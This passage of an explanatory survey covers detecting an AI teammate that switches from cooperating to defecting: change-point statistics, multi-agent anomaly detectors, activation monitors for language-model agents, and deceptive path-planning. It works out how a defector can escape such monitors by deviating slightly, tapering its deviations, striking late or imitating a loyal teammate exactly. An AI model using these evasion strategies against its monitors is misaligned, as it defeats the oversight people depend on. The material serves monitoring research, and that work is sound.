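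Their version, OPS-DeMo, adds 1 − p to the error after each action, where p is the probability of that action under the assumed policy. It then subtracts an allowance for ordinary randomness and doesn't let the error fall below zero, much like CUSUM. The allowance is a weighted average of the errors expected from an agent that follows the policy and from one that acts at random.

In the kitchen example, a helpful action adds 0.1 to the error and an unhelpful one adds 0.9. With 95% of the weight on an agent that follows the policy, the allowance is 0.196, so the error tends to fall by 0.016 per step while the robot cooperates and rise by 0.224 per step after it defects. With 80% of the weight on that agent, the error tends to fall by 0.064 and rise by 0.176, so false alarms are rarer but detection is slower. No action can add more than 1 to the error, however improbable it is. An observer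 using log-likelihood ratios could raise an alarm as soon as the robot poured bleach into the soup, but this observer would need more evidence unless its threshold was very low.

Mridul and colleagues tested OPS-DeMo in another hunting game, where the partner switched between two known targets every 100 steps. Episodes lasted at most 40 steps, so at most two in five contained a switch. The observer's reward averaged 90.0 per episode, compared with 60.1 for an agent trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method, and varied much less. The standard agent could not track the partner's target, so the comparison shows the value of modelling the partner at all but is weak evidence of how well this detector works. The researchers did not report figures for detection delay or false alarms.

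An observer can also estimate how cooperative another agent is, instead of choosing between fixed policies. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) trained a network on games with fully cooperative and fully selfish players. The network could also correctly rank players with intermediate levels of cooperation, which were not in its training data. This is encouraging for detecting partial defection.

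In one of their games, two players gather apples and can temporarily knock each other out with a beam. The observer's estimate moves only 2% of the way towards each new reading, so it takes 34 steps to get halfway to a new value, even if the network recognises a change immediately. An observer who matched the other player's level of cooperation earned more than one who always cooperated, and the pair earned more in total than when the observer always defected. But detection became less accurate when the other player switched often, because the observer was still adjusting to one switch when the next came. The researchers did not report delays or false alarms.

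### Teammates under an attacker's control

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a more hostile kind of change. An attacker takes over one member of a trained team and replaces its actions with those of a policy trained to minimise the team's reward. The other members each use a neural network to predict the agent's next action from what they can see. They then compute

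ln( p(actual action) / p(most probable action) )

and average it over the episode. The score is zero if the agent always does the most probable thing, and the observer raises an alarm when it falls too low.

The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked episode as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector's AUC was 1 in two StarCraft battles and 0.98 in a game of tag and a foraging game. When the attacker instead fed the agent false observations, the AUC ranged from 0.873 in the foraging game to 0.999 in the battles.

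In a StarCraft battle of up to 150 steps, the average detection delay was under 10 steps, with almost no false alarms. When the attack began at a random point in the first half of the battle, the delay was about 20 steps or less. A later start can slow detection because the detector's score still averages in the agent's earlier good behaviour. Averaging over a shorter window avoids this but makes the score noisier. Keeping false alarms to 1% of episodes required a stricter threshold, which slowed detection further.

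These results can be roughly compared with the theoretical limit. If 1% of 150-step episodes contain a false alarm, the mean time to false alarm is about 15,000 steps. By the formula ln γ / D, a delay of 10 steps would then require about 0.96 units of information per step, three times what the kitchen defector provides. The attacker was quick to detect because it behaved very differently from a normal teammate.

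A false-alarm rate of 1% per episode can be too high if attacks are rare. If one episode in 1,000 contains an attack and the detector catches every one, about ten of every eleven alarms are false.

*Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) replaced the average with CUSUM and extended the method to continuous actions, such as motor commands. Each observer predicts a bell-shaped distribution for the teammate's next action and scores the actual action by its distance from the centre. As long as the teammate behaves as predicted, the score averages −d/2 in every situation, where d is the number of values in an action, so CUSUM can look for a change in that average.

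This version also raises an alarm if the actions are too close to the prediction. With four motor commands, a normal teammate scores −2 on average, while one that always chose exactly the most probable action would score 0. The AUC was above 0.95 against the most damaging attacks in all four simulated environments.

*BARD-MARL* (2026) addresses a related problem, deciding which controllers in a network of traffic signals to stop trusting. It ranks the controllers by how unusual their recorded behaviour is. The ranking can identify a suspect, but it doesn't show when the suspect's behaviour changed.

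### Language-model agents

None of the teammates in these experiments is a language model. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes a detector for teams of language-model agents that uses each agent's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The detector averages the activations from harmless runs and flags an agent whose activations are too far from that average. In teams that work in rounds, it checks every agent in each round. As the task goes on, it gradually updates the average with activations from agents it has not flagged. If it updated the average too quickly, a compromised agent that escaped detection could shift the average towards its own activations.

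The method requires access to the agent's activations, so it won't work for an observer who sees only the agent's behavior, or for a company that rents its agents from a provider that keeps the activations private. It is also designed for agents that someone has compromised, and an agent whose goal drifts during a long task might not show the same internal signs.

The delays reported above come from grid games, simulated battles and robot arms. They are probably a poor guide to delays for language-model agents, whose actions are paragraphs of text or lines of code. These agents have an enormous number of possible actions, and a single action can contain a great deal of evidence. To measure their detection delays from behaviour, researchers would need sessions in which they know exactly when the agent's goal changed, and many ordinary sessions to count false alarms.

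### Scripted partners and known types

| Study | What changes, and when | What the observer knew beforehand | False-alarm rate given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naik and colleagues | an arm's script, between steps 30 and 100; an Overcooked partner, between steps 30 and 50 | every type, from labelled examples | no |
| Saberi Khomami and Vassileva | the task, at episode 20,000 | earlier rewards | yes |
| Ravula and colleagues | a predator's target, at random | every possible target | no, only the effect on the hunt |
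| Mridul and colleagues | a predator's target, every 100 steps | both policies | no |
| Wang and colleagues | a player's policy, at regular intervals | fully cooperative and fully selfish play | no |
| Kazari and colleagues (2023) | control of one agent, at the start or in the first half | normal behaviour only | yes |

Most of these observers knew what they were looking for, like the observer in the kitchen if given an exact f₁. A real defector might do something nobody anticipated. The best evidence that an observer can detect such behavior comes from Kazari and colleagues, whose detectors learned only from normal cooperation and still caught attacks they had never seen. But such a detector may also raise an alarm when a loyal teammate does something new for a good reason. The researchers did not test for this, because they counted false alarms only in episodes where the team behaved as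 it had in training.

The switches are also timed too predictably. Every robot-arm episode contains a switch, with at least 100 steps remaining after it. In Overcooked, an observer who ignored the partner and always raised an alarm at step 40 would be within five steps of the switch about half the time. A network trained on such episodes can learn when to expect a switch, and it may perform worse in a task where most teammates never defect.

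Scripted partners don't adapt to the observer either. The exception is again the 2023 study by Kazari and colleagues, who also used knowledge of the detector to train attackers to do as much damage as possible without looking suspicious. In the battles and the game of tag, the attackers that were hard to detect did less harm. In the foraging game, the detector caught one of these attackers only about 20% of the time, even though that attacker did as much damage as one not trained to hide.

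## Can a defector stay hidden by deviating only slightly?

A defector can stay hidden for a very long time by changing its behaviour only slightly, but it then does little harm at each step. A covert defector weighs both effects when choosing how to behave after it defects. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) calculates how much harm such a defector can do before the alarm if it knows the observer's mean time to false alarm, γ, and makes its deviation smaller as γ grows.

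### Small deviations and long delays

Their observer watches a continuous noisy signal, a Brownian motion, with an average of zero while the teammate cooperates. After the change, the signal drifts upwards by μ per unit of time. If one unit is one step, the noise in a step has a standard deviation of 1, so μ = 0.1 is a shift of a tenth of the ordinary fluctuation. The observer knows μ and runs CUSUM with threshold h. Here D = μ²/2, so Moustakides's formulas from earlier become

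mean time to false alarm = (2/μ²)(eʰ − h − 1)

average delay = (2/μ²)(e⁻ʰ + h − 1)

The observer finds the delay for a given γ by solving the first equation for h and substituting it into the second. With γ = 10,000 and μ = 1, eʰ − h − 1 must equal 5,000, so h is 8.52 and the delay is about 15 steps. Ramtin and colleagues define the damage as μ times the average delay, which is the total shift the defector adds to the signal before the alarm.

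| Deviation μ | Threshold h | Average delay | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.52 | 15 steps | 15.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.01 | 605 steps | 60.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 5,640 steps | 56.4 |

The defector in the last row stays hidden for more than half the time that a cooperative teammate would take to cause a false alarm. The classical logarithmic bound doesn't apply when μ shrinks as γ grows. The delay then depends on the product γμ²:

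- If γμ² grows without limit, the delay is approximately (2/μ²) ln(γμ²).
- If γμ² approaches a positive constant, the delay is a fixed fraction of γ. For γμ² = 1, as in the last row, the fraction is 0.563.
- If γμ² goes to zero, the delay approaches γ itself.

A defection that shifts the signal by μ per step adds μt over t steps, while noise typically moves the signal by about √t. The drift therefore stands out only when t is well above 1/μ². If μ = 1/√γ, where γ is the average number of steps before a false alarm, that takes more than γ steps, and by then even a cooperative teammate would usually have set off an alarm. Ramtin and colleagues call a defector covert when its detection delay grows in proportion to γ, because an alarm is then weak evidence that anyone has defected.

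### The square-root law

Below a certain size, a smaller deviation stays hidden longer but does less total damage. At μ = 0.001 the delay is about 9,370 steps, but the damage is only 9. For γ = 10,000 the formulas give a maximum damage of about 77, at μ of about 0.033 and an average delay of about 2,330 steps. The maximum is about 0.77√γ for both large and small γ, so making false alarms a hundred times rarer allows ten times as much damage.

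The same calculation applies to the kitchen robot that is unhelpful 10% of the time while it cooperates. Its most damaging covert defection is to become unhelpful about 11% of the time. With γ = 10,000, the average detection delay is about 2,300 steps, or more than four shifts, and the robot takes about 23 extra unhelpful actions. A robot that becomes unhelpful 40% of the time is caught after about 22 steps and takes only seven extra unhelpful actions.

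This changes the advice about γ. With the 40% defector, raising γ from 10,000 to 1,000,000 means the observer needs about 15 more steps, which allows between four and five extra unhelpful actions. A covert defector that adapts to the new setting takes about 230 extra unhelpful actions, up from 23.

### Other data and other kinds of harm

Observers usually record separate actions instead of a continuous signal. CUSUM then overshoots its threshold, so the two formulas are only approximations. In their discrete-time paper, Ramtin and colleagues prove that the formulas become exact as the deviation shrinks, provided that the overshoot vanishes. The overshoot does vanish if the record has finitely many possible entries, as the kitchen's does, because when the deviation is small, each action supplies too little evidence to carry W far past the threshold.

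The result also holds for two other kinds of data. With Gaussian (bell-shaped) measurements, a defector can shift the mean by μ, raise the variance from 1 to 1 + σ², or do both. The information per step is then approximately μ²/2 + σ⁴/4, and the defector is covert if μ and σ² both shrink at least as fast as 1/√γ. A robot could therefore hide by becoming slightly more erratic without getting worse on average. With exponentially distributed measurements, such as the waiting times between dishes, the relative change in the rate must shrink at least that fast. For γ = 10,000, a robot that took about 1% longer over each dish would go unnoticed for about 5,600 dishes.

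The square-root law assumes that harm is proportional to the deviation. The discrete-time paper allows the harm per step to be D^ρ, where D is the information per step and ρ is between 0 and 1, and finds that the maximum damage grows as γ^(1 − ρ). (D is the divergence of cooperative from defecting behaviour, which is nearly the same as the usual divergence when deviations are small.) Since D is roughly proportional to μ², setting ρ = 1/2 gives the square-root law. The next table applies three harm rules to the delays above.

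| Deviation μ | Harm per step √μ | Harm per step μ | Harm per step μ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 191 | 60.5 | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | 564 | 56.4 | 0.6 |

If small deviations do disproportionate harm, as in the first column of damage, the maximum damage grows as γ^(3/4) and hiding works very well for the defector. A robot that leaks one secret recipe per shift might be an example. If harm grows with the square of the deviation, the defector does more harm by acting openly, so a short, severe defection is the greater danger.

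### A fraudster who adjusts to suspicion

The defector in these papers picks one deviation and keeps to it. *How to detect a salami slicer* (Ekström, Lindensjö and Olofsson, 2020) studies a defector that can change its deviation at any time. Salami slicing is fraud by many small thefts, and one of the paper's examples is a thief who emptied a transit agency's fare boxes one coin at a time.

In this game, an account balance fluctuates at random, and a fraudster may or may not be draining it. The account holder sees only the balance. At any moment she can pay a fixed cost M to shut out the fraudster, if there is one. She wants to minimise her expected losses, including M, while the fraudster wants to steal as much as possible. Both discount the future at rate r.

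When M is at most √π/(2√r), the game has an equilibrium in which the account holder tracks suspicion, the probability that a fraudster exists, and pays M as soon as suspicion reaches a threshold. The fraudster's rate of theft also depends on suspicion. At the equilibrium rate, stealing one more unit raises suspicion just enough to reduce his expected future theft by one unit. For r = 0.05 and M = 3, the paper's formulas give a threshold of about 68%. The fraudster steals at a rate of 0.73 when suspicion is at 10%, 0.41 at 50%, and 0.25 just below the threshold. He slows down as suspicion grows but never stops, so the account holder eventually shuts him out.

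Better behaviour after a teammate has been acting suspiciously is therefore weak evidence of loyalty, because a defector trying to limit the observer's suspicion would also improve.

If M is larger, Ekström and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the account holder acts partly at random. Once suspicion reaches a certain level, she may pay at any moment, and she becomes more likely to do so as suspicion rises. Above a second level, she pays at once. Between the two levels, the fraudster's expected theft per unit of time equals rM, the amount the account holder saves by delaying payment, so she is indifferent between paying and waiting. In the kitchen, M would be the cost of taking the robot off the shift. When a replacement is expensive, a fixed removal threshold may not be the observer's best policy against a robot that knows the threshold.

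The fraudster is either present from the start or absent throughout, so the game is a better model of a teammate that was always hostile than of one whose goal changes. The game also leaves out a single large theft, on the grounds that a sudden drop in the balance would expose the fraudster.

*Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria*, by Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, studies a similar contest, in which an attacker tampers with the public signal that a group of players use to coordinate, and the players try to notice before they lose much. The paper derives a class of attacks with the best possible tradeoff between impact and detectability, and shows that a generalized CUSUM is asymptotically optimal for detecting them. So even when a defector hides as well as it can, a CUSUM-type detector may still perform as well as any detector could.

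### What each side has to know

A covert defector doesn't need to know γ precisely. If its estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, its choice of μ is wrong by a factor of about three, and it does only about a quarter less damage than the maximum. Ramtin and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper they wrote with others about an adversary that doesn't know γ and varies its deviation over time.

Varying the deviation can remove the need to know γ altogether. Lo and Bloch (2026), in *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection*, use a general inequality that shows why. Whatever test an observer uses,

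P(missed detection) + P(false alarm) ≥ 1 − √(K/2),

where K is the total information in the record, added up over all steps. Suppose a defector shifts the signal by 0.1 at its first step, and by 0.1/k^0.6 at its k-th. The total information then never exceeds 0.028, so the two error probabilities add up to at least 0.88 however long the observer watches. The damage is about 10 after 10,000 steps and 63 after a million, and it has no upper limit. This is much slower than the best constant deviation, but no observer can ever reliably detect it.

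Staying hidden may also take resources. In *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of Transient Adversarial Attacks* (2022), an adversary uses its resources to make abnormal observations harder to detect, while an observer applies the Shewhart rule.

The square-root law fails if the observer prepares only for obvious defection, because the formulas assume that the observer's CUSUM uses the true value of μ. Suppose the CUSUM is designed for μ = 1, with the threshold of 8.52, and the defector chooses μ = 0.08. The log-likelihood ratio then averages −0.42 per step even after the defection, so W tends to fall and an alarm comes only by chance, after about 3,600 steps. The damage is about 290 instead of 77. With γ = 1,000,000, the best deviation against such a detector does damage of about 16,700, compared with 770 against a detector that uses the true μ.

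One remedy is to run a separate CUSUM for each of several deviations, as with the robot arm's three scripts. With four CUSUMs, each needs a γ about four times as large, which by the square-root law only roughly doubles the maximum damage from the deviations they cover.

The observer also has to know how loyal robots normally behave. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) notes that the square-root law may fail when the party trying to detect a hidden message is uncertain about the normal noise. If the observer in the kitchen knows only that loyal robots are unhelpful between 10% and 11% of the time, a robot can go from 10% to 11% indefinitely without being detected, and its extra unhelpful actions grow in proportion to time. To estimate a 10% rate with a standard error of half a percentage point, the observer needs about 3,600 cooperative steps, or seven shifts.

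Finally, the record has to contain the harmful part of the behaviour. *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* studies a controller that sends commands to an actuator and sees the resulting states but not the actuator's actions. The paper establishes conditions under which the actuator can deviate covertly over an infinite horizon.

### One shift or many

The length of a 500-step shift limits the damage a covert defector can do. With μ = 0.033, it can do at most 16.5 damage in the whole shift, compared with an average of 77 if it could continue until the alarm. To do more, it has to deviate further, which makes it easier to detect. With γ = 10,000, no constant deviation can do more than about 57 damage on average within one shift, and approaching that limit requires a μ of about 0.11 from the first step. The limit is even lower for a robot that defects at step 300, because it has only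 200 steps left.

A shift can also end before the observer has enough evidence to identify a slight defector. Suppose the kitchen robot is unhelpful 11% of the time for a whole shift. The total information is 0.27, so by Lo and Bloch's inequality the probabilities of accusing a cooperative robot and of missing a defector add up to at least 0.63. A cooperative robot averages 50 unhelpful actions per shift, with a standard deviation of 6.7, and the defector averages 55, so a rule that accuses no more than 5% of cooperative robots would catch only about 18% of these defectors.

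The longer the task, the less a defector can deviate at each step for the same chance of escaping detection, and the total harm grows as the square root of the number of steps. Researchers first found this law in hidden communication, where a sender can pass only about √n bits over n uses of a channel without a listener noticing. *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations* (2026) proves a version for someone who slips extra jobs into another person's queue. The number of jobs that can stay hidden over n busy periods grows as √n, and if the number inserted grows any faster, the queue's owner can detect them reliably.

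A defector can also hide more when normal behaviour is noisier. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) studies a communication problem in which the hidden message can be longer when more noise is left in the listener's detector, including noise from imperfectly subtracting the public signal. In the kitchen, if cooperative robots were unhelpful 2% of the time instead of 10%, the maximum damage for γ = 10,000 would fall from 23 extra unhelpful actions to about 11. A model that explains more of teammates' ordinary variation would also reduce the damage a defector could hide.

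Five extra unhelpful actions in a shift may not matter much, but the robot can repeat them in every shift. If the observer resets W to zero each morning, the robot can continue with little more risk of an alarm than a cooperative robot has. If the observer carries W over and uses a CUSUM designed for a deviation of this size, the alarm takes between four and five shifts on average.

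## Why is a late, decisive defection so hard to catch?

A late defector cooperates fully for most of the task and then does as much damage as it can in the remaining steps, whereas a covert defector spreads small amounts of harm over a long time. In the kitchen example, an observer needs about 30 steps of bad behaviour before it can raise an alarm, and a teammate that defects near the end of the task leaves fewer than that.

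How much a late defection matters depends on how much harm the robot can do in a few steps. A robot that becomes unhelpful 40% of the time for the last five steps of a shift takes only 1.5 extra unhelpful actions on average. The danger comes from decisive actions, which do irreversible harm in one step or a short run of steps. If the robot pours bleach into the soup and the guests eat it, an alarm even five steps later is too late to prevent the harm.

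### The chance of an alarm in time

Average delay is a poor measure for this kind of defection because a detector with a short average delay can still be very late in individual cases. Heydari and Tajer (2018) make this point in *Quickest Search for a Change Point* and instead use the probability that the alarm comes within the detection window, the steps after the change during which an alarm is still useful. Any other outcome counts as a failure.

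In *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, the same two researchers derive an exact formula for this probability. Suppose the window is w steps long, and let Lₙ again be the likelihood ratio of action n. The formula uses the sum

Vₙ = Lₙ + LₙLₙ₋₁ + LₙLₙ₋₁Lₙ₋₂ + …, stopping after w terms.

Each term is the likelihood ratio of all the actions since one possible starting step. V is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic without the starting steps whose windows have already closed, so its name is the truncated Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. The result is

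average chance of success = (average of V at the alarm) / γ,

where both the average and γ are for a teammate that never defects.

The proof starts by converting cooperative probabilities into a defector's. If the change comes at step ν, the probability that a defector causes an alarm at step n is the total probability of the cooperative records that cause an alarm at that step, with each record weighted by Lν⋯Lₙ. Adding up these weights for every ν whose window includes the alarm gives V at the alarm. The observer watches for γ steps on average, so dividing by γ gives the chance of success for a change at a randomly chosen one of those steps. The chance of success at the worst change point can't be higher than this average.

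If the window is a single step, V is the likelihood ratio of the latest action. In the kitchen that is at most 4, so with γ = 10,000 the chance of success is at most 4/10,000, or 0.04%. A Shewhart chart attains this limit, and Heydari and Tajer prove that no detector does better for a one-step window, on average or in the worst case. Earlier actions don't help, because only the latest one can belong to a change that can still be caught in time.

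In the kitchen, an observer using the optimal chart has to ignore 999 out of every 1,000 unhelpful actions, chosen at random, to keep false alarms 10,000 steps apart, because even a cooperative robot is unhelpful once every ten steps. A defector is unhelpful at its first step of defecting with probability 0.4, and the observer reacts to one in 1,000 of those actions, so the chance of catching it at that step is again 0.04%.

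### Five steps before the end

If the robot cooperates for 495 steps of a 500-step shift and defects at step 496, the observer has five steps to notice.

Starting from W = 0, CUSUM with the threshold of 9.21 needs at least seven unhelpful actions to raise an alarm, so it can't raise one in that time. Five unhelpful actions in a row add only 5 × 1.386 = 6.93, which is just below even the lower threshold of 7.0. An innocent slip or two sometimes leaves W above zero at step 495, but the detector with the threshold of 9.21 still catches well under 1% of these defections.

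The observer does better with a simpler rule that raises an alarm after k unhelpful actions in a row and ignores everything else. A cooperative robot takes 10 + 10² + … + 10ᵏ steps on average to produce such a run. The table assumes that the robot's last action before defecting was helpful.

| Unhelpful actions in a row | Mean time to false alarm | Cooperative shifts with a false alarm | Defections caught within five steps |
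|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 steps | nearly all | 92% |
| 2 | 110 steps | 99% | 43% |
| 3 | 1,110 steps | 36% | 14% |
| 4 | 11,110 steps | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 111,110 steps | 0.4% | 1.0% |

The defector produces a run of four unhelpful steps if it is unhelpful at steps 496 to 499, which has a probability of 0.4⁴ = 2.56%, or if it is helpful at step 496 and unhelpful at the next four, which adds 0.6 × 2.56% = 1.54%. The total probability is 4.1%.

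The general formula gives nearly the same answer. When this rule raises an alarm, the last four likelihood ratios are 4 and the one before them is 2/3, so V = 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 171 = 511. Dividing by 11,110 gives 4.6%. The difference from 4.1% comes from shifts in which the robot slipped just before it defected, so the run of slips began early.

More sophisticated calculations wouldn't help much. The best rule for a window of two or more steps raises an alarm when V exceeds the value of waiting for another action. After four unhelpful actions in a row, a fifth would raise V from 511 to 1,364, but a cooperative robot acts unhelpfully only 10% of the time, so waiting isn't worthwhile. When V is smaller, waiting is better. For a mean time to false alarm of 11,110 steps, this calculation gives almost exactly the four-in-a-row rule, so 4.6% is about the most any detector can achieve on average.

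If only the last five steps are dangerous, the observer can instead ignore the first 495 and raise an alarm after two unhelpful actions in a row during the last five. A cooperative robot triggers this alarm in 3.7% of shifts, slightly less often than it triggers the four-in-a-row rule, while a robot that defects at step 496 triggers it 43% of the time. Knowing when the damage can happen therefore helps far more than a better statistic. But a robot that can do its damage at any time would defect earlier. And if the observer has to apply this rule to ten separate stretches of a shift, the share of cooperative shifts with a false alarm rises to about 31%.

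### How long a window is long enough?

Reliable detection is possible when the window is longer than about ln γ / D steps, which also sets the shortest average delay. A window of w steps supplies about wD units of evidence, and a threshold that guarantees γ requires ln γ of them. Heydari and Tajer prove that if w stays above ln γ / D by a fixed proportion as γ grows, the chance of success approaches 100%, even at the worst change point. A constant threshold for V is enough here, so the observer doesn't have to compute the value of waiting.

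They don't prove the converse, that shorter windows must fail, but their simulations suggest it. When they set the window to ln γ / D times a constant below one, the calculated chance of success fell as γ grew.

In the kitchen, with γ = 10,000, the critical length is about 30 steps. A robot that defects after step 471 leaves the observer less than that. Starting from W = 0, a CUSUM with a threshold of 7.0 has roughly these chances of catching the defector:

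| Steps left after the defection | Chance of an alarm in time |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 20 | about 50% |
| 30 | about 80% |
| 50 | about 95% |

Detection goes from hopeless to reliable gradually because individual actions are noisy. After 45 steps, one and a half times the critical length, a defector has supplied 14.0 units of evidence on average, but the standard deviation is 5.9, so a fair number of defectors are still below 9.21 by chance.

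Detectors that do well over long periods can also be the wrong choice for short windows. In one of Heydari and Tajer's simulations, the average of a noisy signal shifts by one standard deviation and the observer has two steps to notice. With γ near 100, these were the chances of success at the worst of five change points:

| Detector | Chance of an alarm within two steps |
|---|---|
| Truncated Shiryaev–Roberts | 19.2% |
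| Shewhart | 17.6% |
| CUSUM | 9.9% |
| Ordinary Shiryaev–Roberts | 2.3% |

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts do badly because they start from zero and their thresholds are set on the assumption that more evidence will come. The Shewhart chart treats each step separately, which loses little when there are only two steps. But with γ near 20, the gap between CUSUM, Shewhart and the truncated statistic almost disappeared, so the choice of detector matters most when false alarms have to be rare.

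All of these chances fall quickly as γ grows. At γ = 10,000, which is more realistic for a detector that has to run for many shifts, the same Shewhart chart would catch only about 0.7% of these changes within two steps. A very large change of four standard deviations would still trigger the alarm on a single observation 61% of the time.

Computing the exact value of waiting improves the results slightly. In another simulation with a three-step window, it raised the chance of success at γ near 100 from 68.7% with a constant threshold to 73.4%, but the advantage was small by γ near 200. The computation grows exponentially with the length of the window, so an observer would use the constant threshold for long windows.

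### Defections that end before the task does

A teammate can also defect for a few steps and then go back to cooperating, which statisticians call a transient change. The observer gets evidence of the defection only during those steps, even if hours remain in the shift.

Suppose the kitchen robot is unhelpful five times in a row and then behaves normally. CUSUM's W rises to 6.93, just too low for an alarm, then falls by an average of 0.226 per step and reaches zero after about 31 steps. If CUSUM hasn't raised an alarm by the fifth unhelpful action, it probably never will.

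The usual remedy is to look only at recent actions. Noonan (2021) surveys these methods in *Online change-point detection for a transient change*. If the observer knows that a defection will last L actions, it can add up the log-likelihood ratios of the last L actions and raise an alarm when the sum is too high. With L = 5 in the kitchen, one such rule raises an alarm when at least four of the last five actions were unhelpful. It catches 8.7% of five-step defections, about twice as many as the four-in-a-row rule, but a cooperative robot triggers it about every 3,200 steps instead of every 11,110. The moving sum discards old actions effectively, but the last five often contain too little evidence to identify a defection.

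Baron and Malov (2021), in *Detection and Estimation of Multiple Transient Changes*, describe earlier work showing that the window-limited CUSUM has the lowest probability of missing a burst of known length for a given probability of a false alarm within a given time. Their own work is on bursts of unknown length. They estimate when a burst began and ended by finding the stretch over which the running total of log-likelihood ratios rose the most.

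In the kitchen, this would identify the five bad steps even if the observer looked only after closing time. A review this late can't save the dinner, but it can help the cook decide whether to use the same robot tomorrow.

### How much can one action prove?

So far the observer has recorded only whether an action was helpful. A record of what the robot did can contain much stronger evidence. If a cooperative teammate takes some action with probability p, that action can add at most ln(1/p) to the log-likelihood ratio, because the defector's probability in the numerator can't exceed one:

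ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ) ≤ ln(1/p)

An action that cooperative robots take once in 10,000 steps can therefore supply up to 9.21 units, enough by itself to raise an alarm from W = 0. An action they take once in ten steps can supply at most 2.30. The "unhelpful" entries in the kitchen record supply only 1.386 each because even a defector isn't always unhelpful.

Pouring bleach into the soup would trigger an immediate alarm, but too late to save the soup. Under the formula for the chance of success, this would still be a perfect detection, since the alarm came at the first step after the change. In practice, the detection window has to end before the irreversible act, so the only useful evidence is in the steps that lead up to it.

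The steps before the harmful act can be enough to expose a defector if they are unusual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooperative robot goes to the cleaning cupboard at 5% of comparable moments, takes out the bleach on 20% of those visits, and then carries the open bottle to the stove 1% of the time. If a defector always does all three, these steps supply ln 20 + ln 5 + ln 100 = 9.21 units of evidence, half of it from the last step, and the observer can raise an alarm just before the robot pours.

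A defector can also choose a harmful act whose earlier steps look more like cooperation. A robot that wants to ruin the soup with salt has to fetch the salt, carry it to the stove and hold it over the pot, just as a cooperative robot would when seasoning it. An observer therefore has almost no evidence of defection until the robot pours too much.

### No warning from perfect imitation

If the teammate acts exactly like a cooperator until it defects, its earlier behaviour gives no evidence that it will defect. This holds for any detector, even one with unlimited computing power, and the proof takes only a few lines.

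Let π(a | history) be the probability that a cooperative teammate takes action a after a given history, which includes everything that has happened in the kitchen. A waiting defector uses the same probabilities at every step before ν. For any n before ν, the probability of the record x₁, …, xₙ is then

π(x₁) · π(x₂ | x₁) · … · π(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

for both teammates. (Any randomness in the kitchen itself adds the same factors on both sides.) Any statistic that the observer computes from this record has the same distribution in both cases, so the probability of an alarm before the defection is also the same. If a detector catches 20% of waiting defectors before they act, it also accuses 20% of cooperators over the same period.

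If an observer initially gives the robot a 10% chance of being hostile, and expects a hostile robot to behave perfectly until step 496, then by Bayes' rule its estimate should still be 10% after 495 perfect steps. Likewise, no detector could identify the Saboteur in Overcooked during its cooperative warm-up except by guessing.

If the observer doesn't know when a hostile robot would strike, a clean record can lower the probability that the robot is hostile, but can't raise it. Suppose a hostile robot would strike at one of five equally tempting moments, chosen at random. After three pass without a strike, the probability that the robot is hostile falls from 10% to about 4%. But if a hostile robot would always wait for the fifth moment, the probability should stay at 10%. An observer who assumes the wrong plan can therefore come to trust the robot more just before it defects.

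The proof requires the defector to imitate a cooperator exactly until it strikes. If its behaviour differs slightly while it waits, Lo and Bloch's inequality applies to the steps before the strike. For example, if those steps contain a total of 0.02 units of information, the probabilities of missing a defector and accusing a cooperator still add up to at least 0.9. The proof also covers only what the observer records of the teammate's behaviour, so some other source of information might still distinguish a defector from a cooperator.

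### The last deceptive point

A defector usually has to stop imitating a loyal teammate before it reaches its goal, and researchers in deceptive planning study how close it can get before then. In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina study an agent that moves towards a destination while an observer tries to guess that destination. They define the last deceptive point as the last place on the path where the observer still can't identify the true destination as the most probable one.

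They measure its position by path completion, which is how far the agent has progressed towards its real destination. Counting steps would be misleading, because an agent could walk in circles and appear to have hidden its goal for most of a long path.

Suppose the kitchen's sink and stove are both on the far wall, seven steps ahead of the robot. The sink is three steps to the left of centre and the stove is three steps to the right. A cooperative robot would go to the sink, and a defector would go to the stove. If the defector moves right first, the observer can favour the stove from the first step. If it walks straight ahead first, it stays equally far from both and gives no clue for seven steps. Both routes are ten steps long, so the defector can hide its goal without taking a longer route.

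The robot can't hide where it is going once it is less than three steps from the stove. The stove and sink are six steps apart, so the robot must then be more than three steps from the sink. If they were 20 steps apart and the robot started halfway between them, its first step would reveal which way it was going.

Three revealing steps may still be too few for an alarm. With the softmax model from the corridor example and a temperature of 1, each step along the wall towards the stove adds 2 units of evidence, so the robot arrives with W = 6, below the threshold of 9.21. The observer considers the stove the more likely destination after the first step to the right, but can't raise an alarm before the robot gets there. The last deceptive point limits how much warning an observer can have, and the false-alarm requirement can eliminate that warning.

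Keren and colleagues' worst case distinctiveness, described earlier, measures a similar overlap for an agent that isn't trying to hide. Here the agent chooses its path to make the overlap as long as possible. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, by Price, Pereira and colleagues, extends the idea beyond movement. One concept it uses is the landmark, something every plan for a goal must achieve along the way. For instance, fetching the salt is a landmark both for seasoning the soup and for ruining it, so a robot that has fetched it could still be pursuing either goal.

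### When would a calculating defector switch?

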